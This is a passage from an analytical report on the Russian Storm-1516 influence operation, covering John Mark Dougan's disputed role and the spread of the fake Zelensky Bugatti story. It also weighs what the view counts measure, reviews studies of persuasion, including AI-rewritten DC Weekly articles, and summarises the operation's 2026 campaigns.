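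Dougan has consistently denied running the news sites or working for Russia, but some of his other statements are hard to reconcile with this. He told the BBC, "For me it's a game," and "a little payback." An article on DC Weekly, credited to "An American Citizen, the owner of these sites", ended with his email address. He told the Post that he did not know Korovin, but VIGINUM's report includes a photograph of the two at the same event and lists several conferences that both attended from 2021 onwards. When NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, asked him in February 2026 about Storm-1516's campaign against France and Germany, he replied, "Storm? Never heard of it" (Huet, Wolf and Maitland, 2026, *Russian Influence Campaign Shifts to Target Ukraine’s European Allies Funding its Defense*).

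Researchers who reject Dougan's denials disagree about how much he does. Linvill told the BBC that Dougan might be "a bit player and a useful dupe", valuable to the operation because he is American. He told the Bureau that there was no evidence that Dougan did more than "some web service", and thought it highly unlikely that he was writing the stories, making the videos or coordinating with state media. McKenzie Sadeghi, who has followed the sites for NewsGuard, thinks his role is much larger. She told the Post that the campaign had been more effective than other Russian ones because Dougan understood what would appeal to Western audiences. VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining CopyCop's infrastructure and thinks he may also help create the stories and their supporting material.

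Linvill made his remarks in July 2024, three months before the Post described the leaked documents, and some later evidence suggests that Dougan did more than technical work. In the documents, Dougan explains to Korovin how he uses AI to fill DC Weekly with translated Russian news in a tone critical of NATO. In October 2024, Dougan presented a false accusation on a podcast eleven days before a fake video made a similar one, that U.S. vice-presidential candidate Tim Walz had abused a student. That suggests he helped develop at least one story, or knew what the others were planning.

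VIGINUM's position fits this evidence best. Dougan very probably provided the website for the Bugatti story or the server behind it. It is not known whether he had any part in the invoice, the video or the article.

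## How far the story spread and what the figures measure

Within a week of 1 July 2024, journalists had published several large figures for the spread of the Bugatti story. These were totals of views, posts or articles, and none measured how many people saw the story or believed it.

### The counts on X

| Figure | Source | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 12 million | BBC | Up to about 3 July 2024 | Views on X of posts by several accounts |
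| More than 6.5 million | BBC | Up to about 3 July 2024 | Views of Jackson Hinkle's post, included in the 12 million |
| About 18 million | Mezzofiore | 24 hours | Views of the salesman video on X |
| Nearly 100,000 | Motor1 | First days of July 2024 | Posts on X under the trending topic "Bugatti" |
| Just under 30 | The Bureau of Investigative Journalism | Up to 6 July 2024 | Articles on the Portal Kombat websites |

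A view is one display of a post or one play of a video. Someone who sees the same post twice, or sees the story from two accounts, can add two views. The BBC took its figures from X's metrics but wrote of "people" and "users", and VOA described the story as "reaching 12 million users" in a video script of 7 July. The number of people who saw the story is almost certainly smaller than these figures. If each person saw it three times on average, 12 million views would mean 4 million people, but nobody has published the real average.

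Hinkle's post accounted for more than half of the views in the BBC's total. The other views, about 5.5 million, were spread over several accounts. Both BBC figures are minimums, so this split is approximate. Much of the story's reach on X therefore depended on one activist with a very large following, though users who reposted him will have brought in some of his views.

CNN's total of 18 million views probably overlaps with the BBC's 12 million, because some of the posts that the BBC counted may have contained the video whose views CNN counted. Neither outlet lists the posts it counted, so the combined total could be anywhere from 18 million, if the overlap is complete, to 30 million, if there is none. The BBC gave a minimum, so its figure is consistent with CNN's larger one, even though CNN's covers only 24 hours.

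The 100,000 posts are the weakest measure of the story's spread. Bugatti had launched the Tourbillon less than two weeks earlier, and Motor1 acknowledged that some people were just excited about the car. Others were presumably mocking the story or passing on the dealership's denial. Motor1 also wrote that people believed the story despite its crudeness, but a trending topic doesn't show whether the people posting believed it.

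Even with these reservations, the Bugatti story spread unusually widely, so its figures are a poor guide to the reach of the network's typical story. A few months earlier, the same network had claimed that Zelensky had bought a mansion from King Charles III. According to the BBC, hundreds of thousands of X users saw that story, and a Russian embassy shared it. Clint Watts, who leads Microsoft's Digital Threat Analysis Center, told the BBC that the operation was "not getting mass distribution every single time". He thought that with several attempts a week, some false stories could still take hold during an election campaign.

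### The route into search results

The story also reached people who did not follow pro-Russian accounts. The technology magazine Wired described how it got from X to the top of Google within days:

1. Hinkle and other influencers posted the story on X.
2. Al Bawaba, a Jordanian news site, wrote an article about it that cited "rumors".
3. MSN republished Al Bawaba's article.
4. Google showed the MSN page as the top result for the search "Zelensky Bugatti".

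Al Bawaba's cautious wording did not help much, because an article about a rumour contains the same names and search terms as one about a fact. The article also appeared on MSN, a familiar brand. There were probably few other pages about Zelensky and Bugatti at first, since nobody had reason to connect the two before July.

The people who typed those words had most likely heard the claim already, and some must have been trying to check it, so the search result could mislead careful users. It is unknown how many of them clicked on it. Google's results also vary by place and change from hour to hour, so a page at the top of one search was not necessarily at the top for everyone.

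### Copies on other websites and platforms

French authorities exposed Portal Kombat, a separate Russian network, in early 2024. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted about forty of its sites that focus on Ukraine and about fifty "pravda" sites for different countries and languages. It found just under thirty articles about the Bugatti on these sites and twelve about the fake €100 offer to French voters. The network also linked more than a dozen times to stories on Vérité Cachée and its sister site. These figures measure how much the network published, not whether anyone read it, and the Bureau called the full reach of the sites "difficult to assess".

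Bot accounts from another Russian operation, Doppelganger, promoted the story on X, according to Wired. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026) describes the operation's staff as propagandists who spread fake content under the names of real foreign news outlets. The bot activity doesn't prove that the two operations planned the story together, because bot operators can also pick up a story that is already spreading.

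It is also hard to tell how many people read the story on the dozens of American websites that copied it from RIA Novosti, because no traffic figures are available for those articles. Many of the copies may have had hardly any readers, but they could still be useful to the operation, because a person who searched for the story would find it on what looked like several independent local news sites.

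Full Fact found versions of the story on Threads, Facebook and Instagram as well as X, and users had shared some of them thousands of times. A share is better evidence of interest than a view, because the user has to choose to pass the post on, but people also share posts to ridicule them.

### Corrections and later repetitions

The first denials came within about a day, but by then the story was already spreading widely and it continued to spread. When Motor1 reported that "Bugatti" was trending, it could already quote the dealership's denial.

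X users also attached notes to posts about the purchase. In these notes, according to the VOA script, they pointed out legal errors in the invoice and called it fake. Unlike a carmaker's press release, the notes put the correction in front of people who were looking at the claim. It is not known when the notes appeared or how many of the 12 million views came before them. To find out whether the notes slowed the story, a researcher would need hourly view counts for the posts with notes and for similar posts without them.

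The most visible result was that RIA Novosti and a few other outlets withdrew their reports. This did not remove the copies elsewhere, and RIA Novosti did not explain that the story was fake. Readers of an American site that cited the agency could have looked for the original article, found it missing and still not learned that the story was fake.

The claim was still being repeated three months later, despite the corrections. On 7 October 2024 Billy Te Kahika, a New Zealand preacher and anti-vaccination activist with 28,000 followers, asked in a Facebook video how Zelensky "gets to buy his wife a Bugatti car" and property in Miami. Atkinson (2024), in *Russian disinformation campaign accuses Zelensky of spending millions on cars*, traced both claims to websites linked to Dougan. In the passage that Atkinson quotes, Te Kahika doesn't mention Vérité Cachée, the salesman or the invoice. He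 treats the purchase as an established fact, so pointing out the misspelled address on the invoice wouldn't answer him. One video isn't enough to establish how common such repetitions were.

### Did it change anyone's mind?

No published study appears to have measured belief in the Bugatti story. Researchers would have to ask people whether they had heard the story and believed it, then compare their views on Ukraine with those of similar people who had not heard it.

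In November 2023 DC Weekly published a related story, which claimed that people close to Zelensky had bought two yachts with stolen aid. Brokers involved in selling the yachts denied it. JD Vance, then a senator and now vice president, nevertheless repeated the claim when explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene also shared the story.

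The yacht story shows that a fake from this network can reach people who vote on aid, but not that it changed their votes, since Vance used it to defend a position he already held. Reports on the Bugatti story name no member of Congress who repeated it, so it cannot be credited with the same reach. One possible reason is that Congress had approved a large aid package for Ukraine in April 2024, so its members had less need for arguments against aid that July.

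Surveys give some idea of how receptive the audience was. beSpacific's *One Third of Americans Believe Russian Disinformation* reports on a 2025 poll by NewsGuard and YouGov that tested three false claims spread by Russian state media. One was that Ukrainian officials had stolen between 30 and 50% of American aid for personal use. One in four respondents believed it and more than a third were unsure, so 61% failed to identify it as false. People who believe this would probably also believe the story about a €4.5 million car. But the stolen-aid claim came from an article by RT, and the poll can't show whether stories about yachts and cars made it more believable or appealed to people who already believed it.

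Exposure may also matter less than the numbers from X suggest. Becker (2024) describes a Technical University of Munich study of who accepted Russian claims about Ukraine. People who generally believed in conspiracies were significantly more likely to think the claims were true, and this mattered more than social media did. "Flooding social media with disinformation isn't enough," said Jan Zilinsky, who led the study. If that holds for the Bugatti story, many of the 12 million views had little effect because the viewers either didn't believe it or already thought Zelensky was corrupt. However, the finding is a correlation, and the study came out before the story did.

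### An experiment with articles from DC Weekly

The best evidence on how persuasive the network's material was concerns its ordinary articles. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, 2025) analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023 on DC Weekly, the site that had carried the yacht and Cartier stories. The researchers had downloaded nearly everything the site had published before it was exposed.

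Until 20 September 2023, DC Weekly copied articles almost word for word, mostly from RT and The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site. From then on it used AI to rewrite articles, largely from Fox News and Russian state media. One of the first rewritten articles included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published much less in the two months before the change, so the researchers used the busier period before that as their baseline, which avoids exaggerating the increase. They could not rule out other causes, such as more staff or money arriving at the same time. They also concluded that the site covered a wider range of topics, with more about guns, crime and international news. Part of the evidence is a score for how many topics each article mixes together, which rose from 0.29 to 0.45, though this is not quite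 the same as variety across the whole site.

To test persuasion, Wack and colleagues randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the change and ten from after it. They showed the articles to American adults recruited online and kept 880 responses. Participants rated how much they agreed with an article's main point and how credible they found the website, each on a scale from 1 to 5.

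Articles from both periods substantially increased agreement compared with a baseline. The older ones were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. The site's credibility was nearly unchanged, differing by 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1 (p = 0.513). So AI let the operators publish far more without any detectable loss of quality, though any loss could have been too small for a survey of this size to detect.

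The experiment suggests that AI-written filler like Vérité Cachée's can be as convincing as copied news, at least when the operators don't leave their prompts in the text. It didn't test an invented scandal, a forged invoice or a deepfake. Participants read a whole article at the researchers' request and answered questions about it immediately, while most people who came across the Bugatti story on X probably saw only a headline and a picture.

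### Storm-1516 in 2026

Storm-1516 has grown considerably since then. According to Meduza, Bloomberg identified more than 190 of its fabricated stories between August 2023 and April 2026, including the Bugatti story. The French government had counted 77 by early March 2025. The two counts may use different criteria, but Bloomberg also found that the operation produced stories twice as fast in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. In late March and early April, a new one appeared almost every day.

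The operation still depends on large X accounts, much as the Bugatti story depended on Hinkle's. An account called Johnny Midnight, with more than 630,000 followers, posted almost 60 of the fakes. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment.

Ukraine remains the most common target, with more than 40% of the stories, while another third concern elections elsewhere. Several dozen were about Hungary's election in spring 2026, which Viktor Orbán lost even though the operation had attacked his opponents. His defeat is a good reason not to treat the number of stories as a measure of influence, although he might have lost by more without them.

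More campaigns followed in the second half of the year. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) describes four falsehoods about Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania that circulated between 30 July and 17 August. For some of them the operators cloned the websites of reputable media, whereas Vérité Cachée was an invented outlet. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) reports that fake videos accused three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violence in the two weeks before the American midterm elections in November. The makers added synthetic voices to genuine local news broadcasts in which two of the candidates appeared. YAC News is a small outlet that draws partly on research by the analysis company Graphika.

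The operation also tried to stir up voters before two German state elections in 2026, as Hock (2026) reports in *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation "Storm-1516"*. Data that hackers took from Dougan's devices, which Hock examined, confirm that Korovin's institute financed him. According to Bernhard (2026) in *"Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront"*, the data also include a simulation of a program that Dougan developed to distribute AI-written articles in bulk. The operation can therefore publish with little effort, but it still needs other people's accounts to reach an audience. Hock writes that its network of influencers has brought it significant reach "in some cases".
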